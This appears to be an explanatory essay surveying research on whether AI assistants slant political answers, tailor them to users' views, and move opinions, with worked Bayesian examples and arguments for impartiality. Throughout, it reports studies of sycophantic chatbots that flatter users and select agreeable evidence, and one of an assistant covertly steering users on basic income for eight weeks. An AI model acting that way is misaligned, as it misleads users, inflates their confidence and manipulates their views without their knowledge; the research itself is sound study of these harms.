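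Most models also shifted further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. This doesn't show that they defer more to conservatives, because 20 of the 21 started to the left of the midpoint and so had further to go to reach a right-wing position, as in the example above. Soares and colleagues add that the statements may not have been perfectly matched, which would affect both the starting point and the size of the shifts.

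Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the highest indices, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest. Llama's low score is not evidence of firmness, because the index only measures changes of side. Llama agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition, so it usually accepted both statements in a pair, and its scores on the two largely cancelled out whoever the user was.

Shifts were largest on the economy and public security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Soares and colleagues suggest that developers' safety rules keep answers steady on the topics with the smallest shifts. For corruption and justice, there may be a simpler explanation. Nearly all the models agreed with most statements on that topic, and if both statements in a pair are easy to accept, a model has little room to change sides.

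Model size did not explain the differences. In an earlier paper on German politics, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues also got sycophantic answers when they gave chatbots biographies of voters and politicians. Biographies of supporters of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland influenced the answers more than others did.

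The UNICAMP test does not closely resemble ordinary use. If a developer's only instruction states the user's politics, the developer seems to be hinting that the answer should take them into account. The models also had to reply with one of five fixed phrases. La Banca (2026), in an article on the study titled *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, writes that the models omit facts and opinions that conflict with the user's view. The experiment could not have shown this, because the researchers discarded any answer that contained extra text.

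### How agreement creates false confidence

An assistant that supplies evidence for what a user already believes can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a user says they are 60% sure that cutting immigration would lower rents, and the assistant replies with three pieces of supporting evidence. The user judges that each piece is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, which makes the user about 98% sure.

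The arithmetic is right, but the user has misjudged the source. If the assistant would have found three agreeable items whether or not the claim was true, they are no evidence for it, and the user should still be 60% sure. Another user who started out 60% sure that cuts would not lower rents would, making the same mistake, become 98% sure. The gap between the two users' estimates of the chance that cuts would lower rents would grow from 20 percentage points to 95.

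Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. A person sees some initial evidence *d*₀ and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h*|*d*₀). The person then tells a chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*.

An impartial chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws its next example from the world as it is. As examples accumulate, Bayes' rule shifts the person's confidence towards whichever hypothesis best predicts them. If the true hypothesis is among those the person is considering, their confidence in it approaches 100%.

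A sycophantic chatbot draws its example *d*₁ from *p*(*d*|*h*\*), the distribution we would expect if *h*\* were true. The person doesn't know this and updates in the normal way:

*p*(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁|*h*) × *p*(*h*|*d*₀)

If we average the new belief over the hypotheses people might state and the examples they might get back, we get exactly *p*(*h*|*d*₀), the belief they started with. People as a group have therefore learned nothing, but an individual who keeps getting examples that fit the same *h*\* becomes more and more certain of it, with no better chance of being right.

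The group average stays the same only because Batista and Griffiths assume that people state each hypothesis as often as they believe it. Under this assumption, someone who is 60% sure of a view would state the opposite view 40% of the time. If people always state the view they favour, as in the rent example, the average drifts towards that view whether or not it is true, so the theorem may understate the problem.

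### The number-puzzle experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Wason's students chose their own sets to test, but here a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose them. Each participant saw 2, 4, 6 and then two more sets, guessing the rule after each one and rating their confidence from 0 to 100.

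| Sets shown by the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instruction on which sets to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. The evidence is strong on confidence but more mixed on finding the rule. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance, but the gap between the default chatbot and random examples is too large for that.

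A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. They did no worse than people using the default chatbot, so the choice of examples probably matters more than the praise. People also did better with random examples than with examples chosen to contradict them, which is a reason to prefer an impartial assistant to one that argues with everyone.

A number puzzle is an imperfect model of politics. It has one right answer, and participants had no stake in it and no other source of information. A voter who asks about immigration has usually heard opposing arguments and can read the news afterwards. The question of how much weight to give to people who are not yet citizens also has no equivalent of drawing random even numbers. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker in politics because people hold firmer beliefs, or stronger because developers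 train models to avoid giving offence.

### True facts and warned users

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether restricting an assistant to true statements makes it safe. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states a view, and the chatbot looks at two news items, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the item that best supports the user's view.

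Only 40% of the items point towards the falsehood. But when a user states the falsehood, a fully sycophantic chatbot that never says anything false will still support it unless both items point the other way, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It therefore supports the false view 64% of the time. Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true items reduced the number of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood, but that sycophancy still raised that number.

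Warning users also helped somewhat. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic quickly noticed extreme sycophancy and discounted it, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. They found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot carefully selected true information than when it made things up. Real people would presumably consult other sources during 100 exchanges on one subject, so the simulation is a better guide to how sycophancy can mislead people than to how often it does.

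### Effects on political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested sycophancy on real political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The chatbot was instructed to validate the first group's views and challenge the second group's, and it had no special instructions for the third.

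Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so these experiments show what a deliberately sycophantic assistant can do, rather than what people should expect from an ordinary one. The shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation.

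The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third tested validation and facts separately, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. When the chatbots supplied one-sided facts, people whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than people whose chatbot disagreed. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the selective evidence would therefore leave most of the effect on users' political attitudes.

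Participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, much as people did in the *Generative Echo Chamber?* experiments. They were right about the disagreeing chatbots, because giving conservatives liberal arguments and liberals conservative ones is also a way of adapting answers to the user's views.

The best evidence against the usual fears about sycophantic chatbots comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people faced a selection of 30 decision tasks, including investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22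 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and adjust for it while still learning from the information. Even the sycophantic default gave about 38% of its arguments to the other side, unlike the assistant in the rent example, which supplies only agreeable evidence.

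The experiment gives good reason to doubt that today's assistants polarise people in general. It is weaker evidence about partisan politics, because most of the tasks were economic decisions on which people had probably not formed a firm view. It also doesn't rule out harm to people who never adjust for flattery, and the convergence was weaker among those who used AI less than once a week.

### When wishes and beliefs diverge

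In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) present a theoretical model of an AI adviser that knows more than the user about some relevant fact. The adviser aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A central question in the model is whether users adjust for this flattery.

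Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and subtract it, so they aren't fooled, but they still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser. Subtracting the tilt would recover the truth if the adviser always exaggerated by the same amount, but in this model the adviser also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. This can polarise and radicalise them.

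Egorov and Sonin model a person's political preferences separately from their factual beliefs, though most discussions of bubbles treat the two as one. They find that distortion matters least when preferences and beliefs coincide and most when they diverge. This contradicts the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which the people most at risk already believe everything their side believes.

An illustrative calculation, which is not part of their model, suggests why. Two people both want lower immigration and would like to hear that it would reduce rents. One is already 90% sure that it would, and the other is only 30% sure. Each hears one agreeable item and treats it as three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person goes from 90% to 96%, while the second goes from 30% to 56% and now thinks the claim is more likely true than false. The same could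 happen to a supporter of higher immigration who suspects that it does raise rents.

If this is right, sycophancy most harms people whose doubts might have moderated their politics. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who most need information would get the worst advice. These results come from a theoretical model, and nobody seems to have tested them on real users. The UNICAMP study couldn't test them because an assistant can infer both a user's wishes and beliefs from a label such as "left". Egorov and Sonin propose varying the two separately to measure how far an assistant's advice still responds to the facts.

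### Does adapting to users respect them?

Good advisers adapt to the people they advise. A voter who cares most about rents and one who cares most about refugees should get different answers when they ask which party suits them. The Copenhagen researchers treated it as a fault when chatbots' recommendations didn't follow voters' positions. On this view, an assistant that ignored users' values would be imposing someone else's. Jain and colleagues cite proposals to let users steer models towards their own values, and accept that people will disagree about when a model mirrors its user too much.

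This defence is convincing for values and style, but not for factual claims. An assistant can reasonably explain a housing policy to a landlord in terms of investment and to a tenant in terms of rent. But if it tells one user that immigration probably raises rents and another that it probably doesn't, it misinforms at least one of them. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues, when the user information K changes, the advice may change, but the factual part of M(x|K) should stay the same.

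The selection of facts is harder to judge. A user worried about border security may want figures on illegal crossings, while one worried about labour shortages may want figures on vacancies. Giving each user the facts they find relevant seems respectful, but the truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulation misleads people in the same way. A reasonable compromise is to lead with what the user cares about and still include any fact likely to change their mind.

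Adapting to an inferred identity is harder to defend than adapting to a stated one. Some people who oppose gun control want strong action on climate change. An assistant that gives such a person the typical Republican answer on climate is responding to a stereotype, and the person may never find out.

People may not want on reflection what they enjoy at the time, which complicates the defence that they like agreeable assistants and are entitled to choose them. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics even though these left them less informed, and suggests that users' considered judgements may differ from their behaviour. Demand for agreement evidently has limits too, since people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default.

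Users who want a one-sided case can ask for one, and an assistant that openly supplies it is following an instruction. Zanoni Dias, one of the UNICAMP researchers, told La Banca that users can instead ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against. That is sensible advice for anyone who suspects a slant, but many users of an agreeable assistant won't suspect one.

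## What slanted answers do to opinions, trust and the choice of assistant

Researchers have measured slant in answers that every user receives and in answers that shift to suit the user. Whether such answers put people in information bubbles is a separate matter. The argument that they do rests on four claims:

1. People ask assistants about politics and believe the answers.
2. A slanted answer moves opinions towards its slant.
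3. The movement lasts, or regular use keeps renewing it.
4. The movement drives political groups further apart.

The argument fails if any of these is false, although a slanted assistant could still do other harm. There is good evidence that slanted answers can move opinions. Whether they drive groups apart is much less clear, and depends heavily on whether people with different politics use the same assistants.

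### Asking and believing

Politics makes up a small share of what people ask AI assistants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise such a subject about once every twelve days, though surely a few people ask often and many never do.

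Velez and colleagues add that the people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and that their opinions are the hardest to change. This is a fair point about abortion or a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may have no opinion yet on a local ballot measure.

When people do ask, they mostly accept the answer. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, tested this on 705 Americans with two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express left-wing principles, and the other was set up the same way for the right. Participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after asking a chatbot about it. In the first study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second,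 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Average change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. People also trusted false headlines more after a chatbot called them true, though this effect was smaller. Such mistakes were fairly uncommon. The left-leaning chatbot was right about 90% of the time, and the right-leaning one between 80% and 91%, depending on the study and the kind of headline.

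The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. In the first study, they mattered mainly for true headlines that were awkward for the participant's own side. Trust in these headlines rose less when the chatbot seemed politically distant from the participant than when it seemed moderate. Partisanship therefore did little to protect people from a slanted chatbot's errors, but it didn't stop them from accepting its corrections. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from participants giving the answers they thought the task called for.

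People are also bad at noticing when a persuasive conversation partner is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI models against human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

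### How far one conversation moves people

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people ask a slanted chatbot about an issue they hardly know. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic was something liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife-protection law. The other was something conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. About 81% of participants' first questions to the chatbot just asked what the topic was.

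Compared with Democrats who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the conservative one had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative change of opinion on the conservative topic and about 4.2 times the odds on the liberal topic. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less favourable to the conservative topic.

However, the liberal chatbot did not raise support for the liberal topics more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already raised it in both parties. The neutral chatbot had declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements in a political quiz, so an assistant that refuses to take sides can still change people's opinions. People may approve of the Lacey Act once they learn what it does, so this effect isn't necessarily a sign of slant.

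In a second task, participants played a mayor who had to divide leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Nearly half asked the chatbot for its opinion. Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 after talking to the conservative version. Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 after talking to the liberal version. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but framed the choice differently. For example, the conservative one stressed citizens' safety and the liberal one stressed equity.

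Only 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it reduced its effect. They had fewer than 200 people in the slanted conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also had to instruct the chatbot to be partisan, which makes the experiment a poor guide to the milder slant of an ordinary assistant.

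Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested that milder slant in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and protests in 1968 by students who demanded courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary by GPT-4o, written with no political instruction, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

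Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. The difference is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, but the summaries were factually accurate and nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade. Summaries with a deliberate liberal framing moved the average to 3.67, and those with a conservative framing moved it to 3.36.

The comparison shows that GPT-4o's default text had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but not which was closer to impartial. Both events were also left-wing protests, so any sympathetic account would tend to help the left. Shu and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that GPT-4o usually gave other events a liberal framing too, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

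### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In these experiments, the researchers asked every participant to read or discuss the political material. Velez and colleagues instead tested a slanted assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built a product much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they changed the instructions for one group's assistant. For the next eight weeks, it argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group kept the ordinary assistant. A third group also kept it, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

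Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it relates to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to give the assistant more chances to bring it up. Even so, the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention.

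The estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even on people who did receive the argument, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. A few sentences in the middle of a chat about a household budget are probably a weak form of persuasion. The passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly turn its users into supporters of some policy by changing a few lines of a system prompt. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary fixed slant, because a user who asks "Should we have a basic income?" gets a full answer rather than a passing remark, and a fixed slant can affect answers on hundreds of issues.

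A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid the same participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. This is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues measured for default history summaries, although the subjects and scales were different. A reasonable guess is that a slanted answer moves opinions by around 0.15 standard deviations when someone asks about an unfamiliar or moderately familiar topic. The effect is probably smaller for immigration or abortion, because most people have already heard the arguments.

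### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation, but some have followed people for weeks or months. Velez and colleagues asked their participants about social media again after three weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a one-month follow-up of British adults who had discussed political issues with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their British participants after five to ten months, the longest follow-up so far.

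| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues (social media) | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

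The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of it survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The remaining 1.9 points are a small shift for one voter, but they came from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. However, the AI in that experiment was trying to persuade and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so an ordinary answer with a mild slant would have a smaller lasting effect.

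Regular use could offset the fading. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. In the field experiment, however, Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and have so far seen no clear growth in the effect. They also used earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each user would give the assistant. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move detectably more.

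This is the best available evidence against compounding, but it isn't conclusive, because the total effect was so small that a gradual build-up would have been hard to detect. Nobody has yet followed users of a noticeably slanted assistant for a year.

### Why one slant for everyone need not divide people

Even a large and lasting effect would not necessarily create bubbles. Suppose the left-leaning half of a country averages 30 on a 100-point scale of opinion and the right-leaning half averages 70. An assistant pulls each group from its position *x* a fraction *k* of the way towards a target *t*, so the group's new position is *x* + *k*(*t* − *x*). The numbers below are illustrative, with *k* set at one tenth.

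| Assistant | Left group | Right group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| One assistant that pulls everyone towards 30 | 30 | 66 | 36 |
| One assistant that pulls everyone towards 50 | 32 | 68 | 36 |
| Two assistants, pulling the left group towards 20 and the right group towards 80 | 29 | 71 | 42 |

An assistant that pulls everyone towards 30 has a fixed slant, yet it narrows the gap between the two groups from 40 to 36. Any shared target would do the same, because both groups move a tenth of the way towards it. If polarisation were the only concern, a left-wing or right-wing assistant would therefore be as good as a centrist one. But the target also affects the country's average opinion, which falls from 50 to 48 when the target is 30 and stays at 50 when the target is 50. A shared slant is still dangerous because it affects so many people, even if it leaves them agreeing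 with each other more.

The gap grows only if the two groups have different targets:

new gap = (1 − *k*) × old gap + *k* × distance between the targets

With targets of 20 and 80, the gap grows from 40 to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42. With targets of 30 and 70, it stays at 40. Answers that match people's views therefore widen the gap only if the answers are further apart than the people already are. An assistant that repeated each group's average opinion back to it would leave the gap unchanged, though it might still make people more certain.

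The experiment by Fisher and colleagues mostly fits this picture, because slanted chatbots moved members of both parties in the same direction. Their budget figures show the largest changes among people whose chatbot was on the other side, as the example would predict, since those people had further to move. These figures conflict with the paper's discussion section, which states that people whose chatbot shared their politics shifted even more strongly. Such a shift would be a reason for concern.

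### When one side stops listening

The example assumes that both groups respond equally to the assistant. If it persuaded only the people who already agreed with it, a shared slant could make their views more extreme and leave everyone else's unchanged. In a possible case of this, Shu and colleagues found that their liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, but their conservative summaries had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. If that pattern held for other topics, an assistant with a conservative slant would divide people more than one with a liberal slant. But the pattern may be specific to these texts, since GPT-4o may have written a less convincing conservative account than a liberal one.

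People might even move away from an assistant whose values they reject. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) think they saw this in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, in which 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people whose chatbot argued for cuts and by 0.25 among those with a neutral chatbot. It rose by 0.18 among those whose chatbot argued for an increase.

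Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the case for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the case for an increase, but their figures are weak evidence of a backlash. They count 12 of 35 conservatives as favouring more spending after hearing the case for cuts, only three more than after a neutral conversation (nine of 35). Among liberals who heard the case for an increase, the "over half" seem to be the 52% who did not change their minds. Another 37% moved towards the chatbot's position, and 11% moved away from it.

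*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides much better evidence that distrust weakens an assistant's influence. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person talked briefly with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

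Before the conversation, some participants saw no message and others saw a general warning that AI can be biased. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. Republicans read about mainstream media and progressive websites, and Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites. One of these two groups also read about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a picture of him with a politician from the other party.

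Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less, and the share of people who completely reversed their view was 22% instead of 34%. The general warning made no measurable difference.

The same product became less persuasive to Republicans who read that it leaned left and to Democrats who read that it leaned right. Both warnings made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. A reputation for slant can therefore do harm even when the answers are accurate, and a politician or rival company can create one with a few selected facts.

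Other research on warnings seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports, in the abstract reproduced by beSpacific, that biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes and that warning them about the bias before or afterwards did not help. Fisher and colleagues also found no benefit from recognising a slant. The most likely explanation is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings worked by naming an opponent. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which looks more like defending their own side than calmly adjusting for a known error. If so, people guard against the other side's slant but remain open to their own side's.

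In the example, the discount is too small for a shared slant to push the two groups further apart. Suppose one assistant pulls everyone towards 20. The left group moves from 30 to 29. If distrust reduces the pull on the right group by 28%, from 10% to 7.2%, that group moves from 70 to 66.4, and the gap narrows from 40 to 37.4. For the gap to grow, distrust would have to cut the pull on the right group by more than 80%. That could happen if distrust made people stop using the assistant, because it would then have no pull on them.

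### Choosing an assistant by its politics

If people switch from assistants that lean against their politics to ones that lean their way, most users will hear agreement even if each assistant's slant is fixed. The effect on society would be much the same as if assistants adjusted their slant to each user, without requiring any information about users' politics.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. In the field experiment, people whose assistant had secretly argued against them rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less inclined to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. They did not send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks, so people's stated intentions may be a poor guide to whether they switch, but the researchers were also paying them to stay active.

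People now talk about AI assistants in political terms. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has often called AI "woke", and that campaign donations from AI companies and their executives have inspired a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers. Some developers have responded by marketing assistants to one side. The most prominent example, according to He et al., is Grok, which is promoted as "not woke". Gab advertises Arya's conservative principles.

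The largest dataset on which assistant people actually choose comes from X, where users can ask either Grok or Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

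Users on both sides mostly wanted to check posts by Republicans, and both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So Republicans who chose Grok were not choosing an assistant that always sided with their party. In tests of fixed slant, Grok and Arya also often gave left-leaning answers despite their marketing. When both assistants checked the same post, their verdicts agreed 53% of the time and directly contradicted each other 14% of the time. Users of the two products would therefore sometimes end up with opposite beliefs, but not always in the direction people would expect from the brands.

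An assistant's brand can also affect how people respond to its answers, apart from what the answers say. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the checks made their beliefs more accurate overall. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

An openly partisan assistant may affect how its users feel about the opposing party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers then measured the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. The gap was largest after a conversation with a chatbot that shared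 the person's party and agreed with them, which is close to what a partisan assistant would offer. It was about five points smaller when the chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed, compared with an average gap of 47.5 points at the start.

These differences had disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed people again at least a month later. The comparison doesn't show whether the agreeable fellow partisan made dislike worse or failed to reduce it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found a similar pattern. Some people spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, while a comparison group debated whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on death, as a test of animosity.

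In the second study by He and colleagues, participants chose between two chatbots, each shown with a list of example news sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64% picked the right-leaning one, so more than a third chose the chatbot that relied on the other side's media. The study probably exaggerates how much people would sort by politics in practice, because it offered no mainstream or mixed option and people also care about price, quality and what their employer provides.

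Suppose, again only as an illustration, that people in the two-group example choose assistants in these shares. In the left group, 89% use an assistant that pulls them towards 20 and 11% use one that pulls them towards 80. In the right group, 64% use the assistant at 80 and 36% use the one at 20. The left group's average then moves from 30 to 29.7 and the right group's from 70 to 68.8, so the gap shrinks slightly, from 40 to about 39. The groups would move apart only if more people chose the assistant on their own side, or if the assistants were more extreme.

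But the averages combine people who would move in opposite directions. A typical conservative who chose the right-leaning assistant would move from 70 to 71, while one who chose the left-leaning assistant would move from 70 to 65. Partisan assistants could therefore draw some people deeper into a bubble even as the two sides moved slightly closer on average.

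## The arguments for impartiality as a design goal

The evidence that slanted answers polarise whole societies is weak, so polarisation alone would be a poor reason to want impartial assistants. At least five other arguments support impartiality, and most would hold even if nobody lived in an information bubble.

All five arguments concern an assistant's default behaviour, so it can still write a one-sided speech for someone who asks for one. They apply only to questions on which people reasonably disagree, not to settled ones such as whether vaccines cause autism.

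### Concentrated influence

1. A few companies' assistants answer political questions from many millions of people.
2. A slant in those answers moves some people's opinions, all in the same direction.
3. No private company should have that kind of influence over a democracy, because voters cannot hold it to account.
4. Companies should therefore not let their assistants favour a side.

Anthropic gives much the same reason in its published constitution for Claude, arguing that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than if one person did the same.

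Suppose 10 million people vote on an obscure ballot measure, 5% of them ask an assistant about it, and a slanted answer switches one in 20 of those who ask from no to yes. That is 25,000 votes, which moves the margin by 50,000, or half a percentage point. A newspaper column might persuade its readers at the same rate, but other columns would push other readers the opposite way. If all the leading assistants shared the same slant, they would not offset one another in this way.

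Few conversations with AI concern elections, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. This evidence is a good reply to fears about presidential races, but it is less reassuring about ballot measures and minor candidates, because many voters have no opinion on them until they look them up.

A harder objection is that impartial answers also influence people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) applies to AI models the research on agenda-setting, according to which the subjects people hear about most shape public attitudes and political priorities. When a few models distribute most knowledge, private companies gain the power to set the agenda. An assistant could describe both sides of the immigration debate perfectly and still affect an election by bringing up immigration more often than housing.

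Impartiality therefore removes only part of a company's influence, though that part is the most obviously unfair to one side. Anyone who objects to the concentration of influence itself should also want more companies or outside oversight.

### Autonomy

1. People have a strong interest in forming political views by their own reasoning.
2. An assistant that selects facts or framing to favour a side steers that reasoning, often without the user noticing.
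3. It should therefore not do so unless the user asks.

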